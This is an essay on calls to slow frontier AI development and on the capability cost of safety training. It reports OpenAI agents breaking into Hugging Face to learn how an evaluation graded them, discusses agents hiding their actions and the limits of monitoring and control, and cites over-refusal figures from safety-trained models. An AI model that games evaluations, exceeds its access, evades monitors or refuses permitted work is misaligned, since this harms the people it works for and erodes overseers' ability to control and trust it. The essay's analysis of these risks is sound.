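Häggström argues that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever its competitors do. In *Against SURA*, the writer Scott Alexander (2026) attacks this position, which he calls "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Alexander also prefers a global pause, ideally lasting decades, but wants a fallback in case it never comes. His fallback is for companies that take alignment seriously to stay ahead, then use their lead for alignment research at the last possible moment, when they have the most capable AI to help them. He argues that a company that stops early gives up this chance for a minuscule increase in the odds of a global pause, or none at all.

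The alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, answers that a sensible pause would be conditional. A company would stop its frontier training runs, move the staff to alignment and product work, and invite others to follow. If nobody did, it would resume. This avoids much of the loss that worries Alexander, because the company gives up only part of its lead. Alexander's fallback is weak in another way, because it relies on a company recognizing the last safe moment despite the uncertainty that Häggström describes, and stopping just when it is closest to its goal.

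Whether a conditional pause could work depends on what rivals want. In Carlsmith's example, each of two countries expects a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. A country that expects its rival to rush has good reason to rush too, but if the rival is waiting, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%. A visible pause can change what a rival expects, and therefore the rival's best choice. Carlsmith acknowledges that a pause won't change the behavior of a rival that doesn't believe in the danger.

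### What the case for slowing rests on

The argument for slowing capability work holds only if safety work takes calendar time as well as compute. If it took only compute, a company could buy more chips for its safety team and keep its schedule. Some of the work clearly takes time. Human alignment researchers are scarce and slow, and OpenAI discovered several failures in its long-running model only after staff had begun to use it. Outside evaluators also need time to reach a conclusion, and Amodei wants the public to have time to decide how society should use the technology.

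This premise weakens as AI does more of the research itself, because a company can then use compute to get something like extra researchers. Carlsmith expects this to help a great deal but says the time the AI systems have to work still matters. More capable models are also better research assistants, so slowing capability work delays tools that might solve the problem. A slowdown therefore helps most if safety teams can use the strongest existing models while others may not use them to build stronger ones.

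The case also assumes that companies would spend the extra time on safety. They could do more safety work on each generation of models without raising their budgets. If a company does 60 units of safety work every six months and a generation lasts a year instead of six months, each generation gets 120 units. But the company might cut its safety team once launches became less frequent, or put its best people on algorithms that would let it leap ahead when the slowdown ended. Under Irving's plan, some staff would move to product work, which would help pay for the pause but wouldn't make the next model safer. Carlsmith argues that any agreement to slow down has to set aside computing power and access to capable models for alignment research. Embedded evaluators could check whether a company used them for that, if they can see how it assigns its staff and chips.

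## The view that a company-led slowdown is unworkable, unnecessary or self-serving

People with little else in common objected to Amodei's call for pacing. The Trump administration and the heads of Nvidia and Meta want development to continue at full speed. The researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would rather strengthen society's defenses than rely on holding models back. Dave Karpf, who has analyzed technology executives' manifestos for years, agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but doesn't want the companies to decide what to do about it.

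### Pressing ahead

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. In September 2026 he followed Amodei on stage at a San Francisco conference and said the industry needed no new laws or regulations, as Stanciuc reported in *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce* (2026). Huang thinks a company that finds a product unsafe should pause and fix it, and that companies should otherwise "run as fast as they can". He called choosing between speed and safety "a false choice", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*.

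Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, argues that customers will make companies careful. He says developers have a strong incentive to align their agents because people don't want agents that ignore their instructions. He cites Muse, an AI agent that Meta released late because of safety and security concerns, without asking its rivals to wait too.

But customers mainly care whether an agent does what they ask, and a customer who wants to break into a bank may want an agent that helps. The incidents of summer 2026 also happened while OpenAI was training and testing its models, before any customer could object. Huang's rule has a similar weakness, because it relies on companies to act on the problems they notice. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's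 models began hacking outside systems.

David Sacks, who chairs the President's science and technology council and was the White House AI czar until March, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they want to, but to stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). Dario Amodei wants an antitrust waiver so that American companies can coordinate (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). Sacks replied that companies wanted the waiver so they could "form a cartel". He also opposes an approval process for new models and would rely on the courts, because he thinks product liability and market pressure already discipline developers.

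Liability covers some harms that customers would overlook, since an outside victim such as Hugging Face can sue. It works less well when the damage is more than a company could pay, and after human extinction nobody could collect anything. In September, OpenAI was seeking private funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A company worth that much could in principle pay for the hundreds of billions in damage that Amodei fears from a hijacked internet. But if it took a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion in damage, its owners would expect to lose only $14 billion, while the expected damage would be $1 trillion.

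Sacks has a point about the waiver, because companies allowed to agree on a pace of development might also use the agreement to keep out competitors. But without a waiver, a company that would gladly slow down if its rivals did may have to choose between slowing down alone and racing. Sacks's invitation to slow down therefore helps only companies willing to do so before their rivals.

The best reason to hurry is that delay postpones the benefits of AI. Suppose that more capable AI would add one percentage point a year to economic growth (an invented figure). If that boost started a year late, the economy would be about 1% smaller in every later year than without the delay. For the United States, with an economy of roughly $30 trillion, the loss would be about $300 billion a year. In medicine, people can die because of delay, which is why Carlsmith's rule for how long to wait includes the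 people who die in the meantime.

Amodei replies that people have barely begun to use the AI they already have. He said at the conference that even if development froze, companies would be using "maybe only 5% or 10%" of the technology's possible value. That figure is a rough guess, but if it is close, existing models could provide much of the growth while new ones are delayed.

A lack of more capable models may also hold medicine back less than it seems. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) discusses the objection that AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Suppose a drug needs two years of discovery and eight of trials, and a new model would double the speed of discovery. If the model came a year late, a drug just entering discovery would arrive six months late, and drugs already in trials wouldn't be delayed.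 Only a drug that nobody could find without the model would arrive a year late. Halving the length of trials would save four years, and governments could work on that during a slowdown.

Huang's case also depends on how small he thinks the danger is. Dina reported in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (2026) that he told CBS the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 is zero. A few weeks earlier, he had said that companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control. If the risk is zero, waiting can't reduce it and every month of delay is a loss. By Carlsmith's rule, though, even a small risk can justify waiting if research would reduce it quickly enough.

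Trump's objection is strategic. He rejected a slowdown two days after Amodei's essay, saying that whoever wins with AI wins, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). If Chinese developers don't slow down too, American companies could give up their lead and gain little safety. This is a serious objection to a slowdown by the United States alone, but a much weaker one to a slowdown that China joins, which Amodei hopes will eventually happen.

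### Strengthening society's defenses

Some critics doubt that AI powerful enough to threaten humanity is near. The computer scientist Cal Newport argues that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build superintelligence and that many technical breakthroughs are still needed. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (Newport, 2026), he dismisses recursive self-improvement as an idea that Silicon Valley futurists have promoted since the 1960s. The speed of progress in 2026 makes his confidence hard to justify. The OpenAI agents also broke into other organizations' systems without being superintelligent.

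Narayanan, who leads a research team at Princeton, and Kapoor make a stronger case, which doesn't require AI to stay weak. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet rather than to a new species. They would prepare for catastrophic risks mainly through resilience. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which they published that September, describes this as adapting quickly when something goes wrong instead of relying on people to predict or prevent every harm. For example, a hospital with offline backups can recover from a cyberattack whether the attacker used an American model, a Chinese one or no AI at all.

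Resilience protects people from every developer's models, including those from developers that refuse to slow down. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, a slowdown by a few American companies would protect society only until another developer catches up.

This view faced a difficult test when hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise before a model's release, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity.

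They think the incidents nevertheless support their expectation that AI's dangers will grow gradually, because the agents' behavior became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did. But people only know about the incidents they have detected. More capable agents may be better at hiding their behavior, so the absence of worse known cases becomes less reassuring as models improve.

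Kapoor and Narayanan would put extra money into control rather than alignment. Control limits what an AI system can do even if its aims are wrong, for instance by restricting its internet access or monitoring its actions. They argue that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in if OpenAI had used them. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they describe standards for how companies govern themselves as "a key way to pace the frontier", which puts them closer to Amodei than to Huang.

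The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several of Kapoor and Narayanan's claims, including that AI will spread slowly and that control is enough without alignment. Monitoring works only if the monitor can recognize a harmful action. Control therefore faces a problem that Aschenbrenner raises about alignment, which is that AI systems may write code too complicated for people to check. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that controlling more capable agents will take new research.

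They also make an exception for recursive self-improvement. Narayanan said in a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), that their framework holds unless such a development causes a sudden break with past progress. Kapoor and colleagues have begun testing how close that is by asking AI agents to do open-ended research. Expert reviewers rejected the agents' first papers, but models have improved quickly since then, so the result is a poor guide to what current models can do.

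Resilience is least useful against a disaster from which society can't recover. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes incidents in which people could regain control of an AI system at extreme cost from those in which they couldn't regain it at all. To prepare for the second kind, governments and companies have to invest immediately in reducing what an AI system could attack. They may have a competitive reason to do so, since RAND suggests the ability to manage AI incidents could become a strategic advantage for firms and nations.

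Stronger defenses also take time to build. Kapoor and colleagues believe that AI will transform society only as fast as people and organizations can change, and the same limit applies to hospitals replacing old software or regulators learning to oversee AI agents. If models improve faster than these institutions can adapt, society becomes more exposed with each new generation of models. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down "can buy valuable time", although they criticize people who treat it as the main way to keep society safe. The slow pace of institutional change that they describe is a good reason to combine resilience with a slowdown.

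### Distrust of the companies

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but objects that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, which can revise them whenever they get in its way. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the essay appeared, and Karpf writes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public."

Karpf's main example is the embedded evaluator, which Amodei compares to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can impose large fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If the company's backers paid them as much as its engineers earn, they would depend on the people they were supposed to check. If they earned a fifth as much, many would eventually apply for jobs at the company. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur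 Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in scandal.

The evaluators have since addressed some of these concerns through their terms on pay and publication. But an evaluator may still hope for a job at the company, and the company can still end a voluntary arrangement. Only a government could force it to keep evaluators it no longer wanted.

Governments may already have some of the power they need. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, argues that existing law covers AI companies. *A Reminder From Lina Khan* (Wright, 2026) describes a 1934 Supreme Court decision that outlawed race-to-the-bottom conduct. Sacks also thinks existing law is enough, but Khan wants public enforcers to use it against the companies.

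Others suspect that the companies want a slowdown because it would be profitable. *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, which EconoTimes republished from The Conversation, says a slowdown could put off stricter laws and give companies time to recover what they have spent. It adds that expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could hold back smaller and Chinese rivals. It also suggests that a slowdown could be a convenient excuse for a plateau in progress, but models have kept improving since the article appeared.

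The Chinese state newspaper Global Times makes a similar accusation in *GT Economic Investigates* (2026). Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the paper that leading companies want to turn a temporary technical lead into lasting barriers for others. Liu Dian of Fudan University argued that the cost of audits and safety tests would slow competitors more than the leaders. To illustrate, if compliance cost every developer $50 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, but half the revenue of one with $100 million.

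The timing of Amodei's essay adds to the suspicion, since it appeared the day after reports that Anthropic hoped to raise $100 billion at a valuation of around $2 trillion. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, notes that the warnings also came as cheaper Chinese models were eroding the American companies' commercial advantage. Global Times has an interest too, since its article promotes China's freely downloadable models as the alternative.

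### Testing the charge of self-interest

Even if the executives have all these motives, the danger may be real. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it. We should*, accept that the executives may be acting out of self-interest but warn that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. People who play down the risk can have motives too. Nvidia, for example, sells more chips when AI companies race. MIRI was warning about AI long before today's AI companies existed, so the case for concern doesn't depend on trusting Amodei.

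The July statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown came about six weeks before the reports of Anthropic's share sale. Its signers included senior executives at competing companies, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (Nolan, 2026). They can't all have been trying to protect the same company's lead, although their employers might all gain from rules that kept out newcomers.

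The companies' behavior around their share sales is harder to interpret. Altman said that OpenAI would delay its sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", but the company was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Anthropic warns in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but this is weak evidence of sincerity because companies have to tell investors about serious risks.

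Better evidence comes from sacrifices that a company makes when its rivals don't, such as OpenAI's two-week halt to reinforcement learning in August. Anthropic agreed to host evaluators before its competitors did, but that is a small sacrifice compared with delaying a model. Global Times cites a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic hadn't slowed its own work while urging others to slow down. It also lists Anthropic's computing contracts, including more than $100 billion promised to Amazon over ten years. Anthropic also needs chips to serve existing models to customers, so the contracts don't prove hypocrisy, but a company with such large bills has a strong reason to keep any slowdown short.

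Amodei doesn't ask people to trust Anthropic's record alone. He told the San Francisco audience that companies should examine their own practices after a rival's accident, and added, "I'm sure we're not perfect." When he signed the White House accord, which leaves companies largely to police themselves, he called it only "a start". His later call for laws requiring audits and embedded evaluators partly meets Karpf's demand for government enforcement.

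It doesn't settle who should write those laws. Limits on chip exports, for example, might both reduce the danger and hurt Anthropic's competitors, and Anthropic is badly placed to judge how large each effect would be. A government could consult the companies about what is technically possible but have people with no stake in the result set the requirements and choose the evaluators. It could also apply the most expensive requirements only to models with dangerous capabilities, which would spare most small developers the costs that Liu describes.

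## How much capability safety training costs a model

How much a developer gains by doing less safety training depends on the alignment tax, which is the capability a model loses to that training. Published measurements range from a small gain in capability to the loss of two-thirds of a model's reasoning score, and much of the variation comes from how researchers carried out the training.

### Choosing a weight

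In symbols, the total reward that a developer tries to maximize in post-training is:

J = J_capability + λ·J_safety − β·D

Here J_capability and J_safety are the average task and safety rewards, and D is the drift from the starting model. The weight λ sets how much safety reward counts relative to task reward. At λ = 1, a safety gain of more than 0.01 outweighs a 0.01 loss in task reward, while at λ = 2 a gain of more than 0.005 is enough.

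Developers usually measure drift with the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the old and new models give to each word. Suppose that when someone asks for a dangerous recipe, the starting model begins its answer with "Sure" 90% of the time and "Sorry" 10% of the time. The drift on that request is 0.51 if training makes the two words equally likely, and 1.76, more than three times as much, if training swaps their percentages. On a request for a cake recipe, which both models answer the same way, the drift is zero. The penalty therefore discourages large changes especially strongly, and it also discourages changes that earn no reward.

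Nobody can calculate the best λ in advance, but a developer can train several small versions of a model and compare them. The scores in this table are invented:

| λ | Dangerous requests the model helps with | Harmless requests it refuses | Coding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 1% | 71.5 |
| 0.25 | 8% | 2% | 71.3 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 3% | 71.0 |
| 1 | 0.2% | 6% | 70.0 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 15% | 66.0 |

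Suppose the model will receive 1,000 dangerous requests a day and 100,000 harmless ones on sensitive subjects. Raising λ from 0.25 to 0.5 prevents 60 dangerous answers a day but causes 1,000 more wrongful refusals, or about 17 for each dangerous answer prevented. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 prevents another 18 dangerous answers a day, but adds 3,000 wrongful refusals and lowers the coding score by one point. Raising it from 1 to 2 prevents one more dangerous answer a day, but adds 9,000 wrongful refusals and lowers the coding score by another four points.

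A developer that would accept 200 wrongful refusals to stop one dangerous answer should choose λ = 1, provided it can accept losing the coding point, while one that would accept only 100 should stop at 0.5. Which of them is right depends on how much harm a dangerous answer does, which the table doesn't show. A developer might reasonably use a much higher weight for biological weapons than for picking locks.

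### Measuring the loss

The measured tax is the score without safety training minus the score with it. For coding at λ = 1, the table gives 71.5 − 70.0, or 1.5 points. Some researchers count the tax as zero when safety training raises the score, which hides the improvement.

Subtracting one score from another also makes the result sensitive to chance. If a model gets 80% on a test of 500 questions, its true ability could easily be three points higher or lower. AIME 2024, a popular mathematics test, has only 30 questions, so one more right answer raises the score by 3.3 points. A loss of a point or two on one test is therefore hard to distinguish from no loss.

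Many researchers don't check whether a difference in benchmark scores could be due to chance. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. It also cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found 29 were highly saturated, meaning that the best models' scores were too close together to distinguish the models well. A saturated benchmark can miss a real loss in capability, because a model may get worse at hard problems and still answer all the easy ones.

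### How safety training disturbs other skills

Safety training can interfere with a model's other skills because the same parameters help it write code, recall facts and decide whether to refuse. Sun and colleagues compare this interference to catastrophic forgetting, in which a machine learning system loses some of its ability to do an old task when it learns a new one.

The drift penalty helps only partly, because it limits how much the model changes overall without distinguishing changes that damage other skills from those that don't. Sun and colleagues propose orthogonal gradient projection, which at each training step removes the part of the safety update that would affect general skills.

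The method is easiest to see in a model with just two parameters. Suppose the coding score rises fastest when the parameters move in the direction c = (0.6, 0.8), and safety training proposes the step s = (1, −2). To find the effect on coding, multiply the matching numbers and add the results:

s·c = (1 × 0.6) + (−2 × 0.8) = −1.0

The result is negative, so this step would make the model worse at coding. The method subtracts the part of the step that lies along the coding direction:

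s′ = s − (s·c)c = (1, −2) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, −1.2)

The new step has no effect on coding, since (1.6 × 0.6) − (1.2 × 0.8) = 0. By the same multiplication, it improves safety by 4, compared with 5 for the original step, so the model keeps 80% of the safety gain.

The method removes the overlap even when it helps. If the safety training step had been (2, 1), it would also have raised the coding score, since s·c = 2.0. Projection changes the step to (0.8, −0.6), which eliminates the coding gain and 80% of the safety gain. It would be better to project only when the two goals conflict.

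In a real model, the step has billions of numbers instead of two. Sun and colleagues use 100 to 200 examples for each of two general abilities, helpfulness and truthfulness, to estimate the directions to protect. They recalculate these directions every few steps because they change as the model does. The guarantee is approximate in practice because it holds exactly only for infinitely small steps.

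They tested the method on two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using 10,000 safety examples. These are some of the results for the smaller one, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning followed by preference optimization:

| Training | Safety on harmful prompts | Following instructions | Short factual questions | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 44.8 | 64.3 | 3.3 | 73.5 |
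| Ordinary safety training | 95.5 | 51.9 | 0.5 | 72.1 |
| Averaged with the starting model | 73.4 | 60.4 | 1.6 | 72.9 |
| General examples mixed in | 73.2 | 56.9 | 3.5 | 70.9 |
| Gradient projection | 97.1 | 64.0 | 3.0 | 70.6 |

Ordinary safety training lowered this model's instruction-following score by 12 points, and projection recovered nearly all of them without making the model less safe on harmful prompts. General knowledge fell further with projection than without it, perhaps because the researchers hadn't chosen it as an ability to protect. On the other model, Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary training lowered the instruction-following score by 24 points. Projection recovered 14 of them, but the safety score fell from 99.9 to 94.5.

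Sun and colleagues report an average gain of 42.7% for Qwen with projection and 34.0% without it. These averages combine percentage changes on safety and capability tests. Most of the improvement comes from the short factual questions, where the score rose from 0.5% to 3.0%, a sixfold increase on a test that the model almost completely fails either way. The individual scores are better evidence, as the researchers advise.

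Projection also takes more compute than ordinary fine-tuning. In one comparison, training took 1 hour 49 minutes with ordinary fine-tuning, 2 hours 56 minutes with projection, and just over four hours with general examples mixed in.

### When the loss is avoidable

In *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) develops a theory of how much capability a model has to lose in safety training. The theory assumes that safety and each capability correspond to directions in the model's internal representations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Experiments support this assumption for simple concepts such as refusal, though less clearly for subtle ones.

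The tax then depends on the angle α between the safety direction and the capability direction. If B is the total amount that training may change the representations, which the drift penalty limits, the best safety gain available for a given change in capability is:

safety gain = (capability change × cos α) + sin α × √(B² − capability change²)

Suppose B is 1 and the angle is 120 degrees, so that the two goals partly conflict. A developer that accepts no loss of capability can get a safety gain of 0.87. Giving up 0.25 of capability raises the safety gain to 0.96, and giving up 0.5 raises it to the maximum of 1. As in the invented table of weights, the last small improvement in safety requires by far the largest loss of capability for its size.

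Young defines a tax rate, τ, which equals cos²α when there is one capability. A developer that holds that capability fixed can still obtain √(1 − τ) of the maximum safety gain. When the angle α is 120 degrees, τ is 0.25 and the developer can obtain 87% of the maximum gain. At 90 degrees, τ is zero and the developer can obtain the full gain without losing any capability.

Because the rate is a square, it is also 0.25 at 60 degrees, where the maximum safety gain comes with a capability gain of 0.5. Young's formula allows for this negative tax, but the rate alone doesn't distinguish it from a real loss. A high rate shows that safety and a skill are closely connected, but the developer still has to find out whether making the model safer improves or weakens that skill.

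The theory usefully divides the tax into a reducible part and an irreducible part. A model represents far more features than it has dimensions, so unrelated features overlap a little by accident, though less so in models with more dimensions. In Young's model, the accidental part of the tax rate is roughly the number of unrelated capabilities divided by the number of dimensions. With 400 such capabilities, it would be 0.1 in a model with 4,000 dimensions and 0.025 in one with 16,000. The improvement disappears if the number of capabilities grows as fast as the number of dimensions.

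Some of the capability loss can't be removed because useful and harmful tasks require largely the same skills. A chemist needs much of the same knowledge to make a medicine as to make a poison, and a writer who can persuade can often manipulate. Making the model larger doesn't separate these skills. Young suggests measuring the loss on each task across models of increasing size. If the loss shrinks, engineering can probably remove it, but if it levels off, the developer has to choose between safety and capability.

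No such test has yet confirmed the theory. The theory describes small changes near the starting model and average behavior, so it doesn't cover users who deliberately search for weaknesses. It also takes the safety direction as given, but a developer could be wrong about which direction is safe and still move the model that way with little loss of capability.

### Early results on size

The earliest experiments fit the idea that larger models lose less capability. In 2022, Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* found that small models did worse on a range of language tests after this training, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did as well as before or better. AE Studio's claim that alignment can improve large models is based on this paper.

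That training rewarded helpfulness as well as harmlessness, so the result doesn't isolate the cost of the safety part. It does show that a developer can train a large model for both without an overall loss on standard tests, which is what matters to a company deciding whether to do the training.

Two years later, Lin and colleagues measured the tradeoff in detail in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2024). Young reports that the best balance came from averaging the model's parameters from before and after alignment. A mix of 30% old and 70% new, for example, undoes 30% of the change to every parameter. By Young's theory, this method is good but not optimal, and using a different mix for each layer comes closer to the ideal.

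Averaging recovers capability partly by undoing safety training. In Sun and colleagues' experiments on Qwen, averaging restored more than eight of the 12 points the model had lost on following instructions, but its safety score dropped from 95.5 to 73.4. A developer that looked only at the capability scores would see most of the loss recovered and miss the drop in safety.

### Larger losses in reasoning models

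The problem returned with models that reason at length before they answer. Huang and colleagues found in *Safety Tax* (2025) that safety training can badly weaken this reasoning. They also built DirectRefusal, a training dataset that pairs harmful requests with a short, fixed line of reasoning followed by a refusal.

In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained s1.1-7B, an open reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, on about 1,000 safety training examples. Its score on a set of 500 math problems fell from 81.4% to 10.2%.

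Xie and colleagues suspected that the problem came more from how the examples were written than from what they taught. People or other AI models had written them, so the training taught the model to imitate an unfamiliar style of thinking as well as to refuse. The researchers therefore had the model rewrite each example in its own words before training on it. They kept the original when the rewrite was too long or turned into commentary about the task.

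The table gives average scores on four reasoning tests and three safety tests. STAR-1 and R1-ACT are other sets of safety examples, with longer reasoning about whether a request is harmful.

| Training examples | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 57.8 | 38.3 |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 99.5 |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten | 48.7 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 98.4 |
| STAR-1, rewritten | 44.1 | 98.1 |
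| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 98.4 |
| R1-ACT, rewritten | 42.3 | 98.4 |

Rewriting the DirectRefusal examples cut the loss from 39 points to nine. The rewritten examples taught the same lesson as the originals, so most of the original loss wasn't necessary for safety. Rewriting the STAR-1 examples helped much less, though, and every version still left the model clearly worse at reasoning than before.

As Xie and colleagues added more of the original examples, accuracy on the math problems fell from 56.6% to 16.4%, and the model's answers looked less and less like its earlier ones. When they kept the number of examples at 600 and rewrote a growing share of them, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. This supports their explanation, although something else could have caused both the change in style and the loss of skill.

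Training on just ten DirectRefusal examples raised the model's average safety score from 38.3% to 89.3%, which suggests that it could already recognize harmful requests and only had to learn to refuse them. But it also refused about half of the harmless requests in a test of over-refusal, up from none before the training.

The loss disappeared when the researchers trained a small add-on with the rewritten examples instead of adjusting the whole model. Safety rose to 98.7% and reasoning to 59.2%, slightly above the starting model's score. But an add-on doesn't reliably prevent this loss. When Sun and colleagues used a similar method on Qwen, its score for following instructions fell from 64.3 to 29.4, far below its score after ordinary training.

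### Training for both at once

A developer can also train a model on safety and reasoning together, to catch conflicts between them during training rather than repair the damage afterwards. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with reinforcement learning. At each step, the method calculates separate updates for safety and reasoning, and adjusts the safety update only if that update would harm reasoning. In the two-parameter example, it would change the step (1, −2) but leave (2, 1) alone.

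They also divide the safety reward into four parts, which another AI model grades. The model being trained has to recognize in its reasoning that a request is harmful, avoid harmful content throughout, reach an answer that agrees with its reasoning, and offer the user something useful instead. With a single grade, it could earn a reward for refusing politely after working out the dangerous answer in its reasoning.

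The researchers say the method effectively eliminates the safety tax, and their results come close to this on average. The safety score of a 7-billion-parameter version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while its score on math, coding and knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8. The 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter versions also became much safer, and their average capability scores rose slightly. The full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86.6 to 85.3 on general knowledge, while the share of harmful requests it handled safely in its reasoning rose from 38% to 73%.

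Averages can hide a loss in one skill, however. The 7-billion-parameter model lost six points on one of the two coding tests, and small gains on three other tests offset less than half of that. The training also included math and coding problems, which alone could have raised the scores. A better comparison would train another copy of the model on the same problems without any safety training. The special adjustment for conflicts accounts for only a small part of the result, since without it the 7-billion-parameter model scored 2.5 points lower on math and about one point lower on coding.

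Much of the remaining loss in usefulness comes from refusals. The starting model refused 5% of harmless requests across three tests, and 48% after safety training without any countermeasure. Training on harmless requests that look dangerous brought this down to 22%. A company selling the model to doctors or security researchers would probably notice those refusals long before it noticed a one-point change in general knowledge.

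### Starting in pretraining

All of these methods change a model that has already learned most of what it knows. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) intervened earlier. They suspected that models learn how an AI is supposed to behave partly from what people write about AI, much of which describes AI deceiving people or seeking power. To test this, they trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the text about AI.

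Researchers trained one model on text that included about 1% artificial articles, stories and papers in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and behaves well. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. The ordinary model, trained without the added text, chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with it. On scenarios from textbooks for which the researchers had written no matching text, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

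The difference lasted through post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the other model. This is a large benefit, but choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well through hours of work with real tools.

Average scores on seven capability tests fell from 49% to between 45% and 47%, depending on when the researchers added the text. Adding it throughout training lowered scores the most, including by 11 points on both a science test and a test of everyday physical reasoning. When they added it only in the last 1% of training, scores on those two tests fell by two and three points. Each full run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip, so the researchers couldn't repeat the runs to see how much of the difference was chance.

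If this approach works in larger models, a developer could probably use a smaller λ in post-training, because there would be less to correct. The developer could also add the text to an existing model near the end of its pretraining, without paying to restart pretraining.

### From small open models to the frontier

Most of these experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller and weaker than those that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell. The researchers also usually trained a finished model further on safety alone. Frontier developers can mix safety examples with everything else they want the model to learn, which makes it less likely to lose other abilities. The largest losses, such as the fall from 81% to 10% in math, show what can happen when safety training is added late and separately, but they are poor estimates of how much capability a careful developer would lose.

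Model size probably helps too, as the 2022 results and Young's theory both suggest, but it doesn't solve the problem by itself. When Xie and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on the DirectRefusal examples, its reasoning average still fell from 68.4% to 47.0%, and rewriting the examples brought it back only to 60.1%. The DeepSeek-R1 result, the closest to frontier scale, showed a loss of about one point, but the main comparison at that size covers only general knowledge, not math or coding.

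Besides refusals, frontier developers want safety training to teach an agent to respect its limits during hours of work, even when breaking them would be the quickest way to finish. This could reduce capability more than teaching a model to decline dangerous questions does, because the persistence that makes an agent useful also helps it get around obstacles. It could also reduce capability less, since customers want agents that follow instructions. The experiments on small models can't show which is right, because those models are too weak to do such work.

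The mechanism behind the loss and the ways of reducing it are likely to carry over to frontier models, but the size of the loss is not. To measure that size, a frontier developer would have to train a second copy of its model without the safety examples and compare the two on long tasks as well as short questions.

### Removing a dangerous skill

In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI deliberately gave up some capability in its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by removing material about cyberattacks from its training. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

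Moonshot had a particular reason to do this inside the model, since it planned to publish the weights and anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's classifiers or monitoring. A company that keeps its weights private can leave the skill in place and restrict who uses it, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

The alignment tax, in the usual sense, is whatever capability legitimate users lost along with the attackers. The 9.5-point loss itself doesn't count, because it was the purpose of the change. Security staff who test their own systems need many of the same skills as attackers, so hacking is a good example of the overlap that Young considers irreducible. Ordinary programmers may have lost little, since Moonshot says the released model rivals the best American models at coding.

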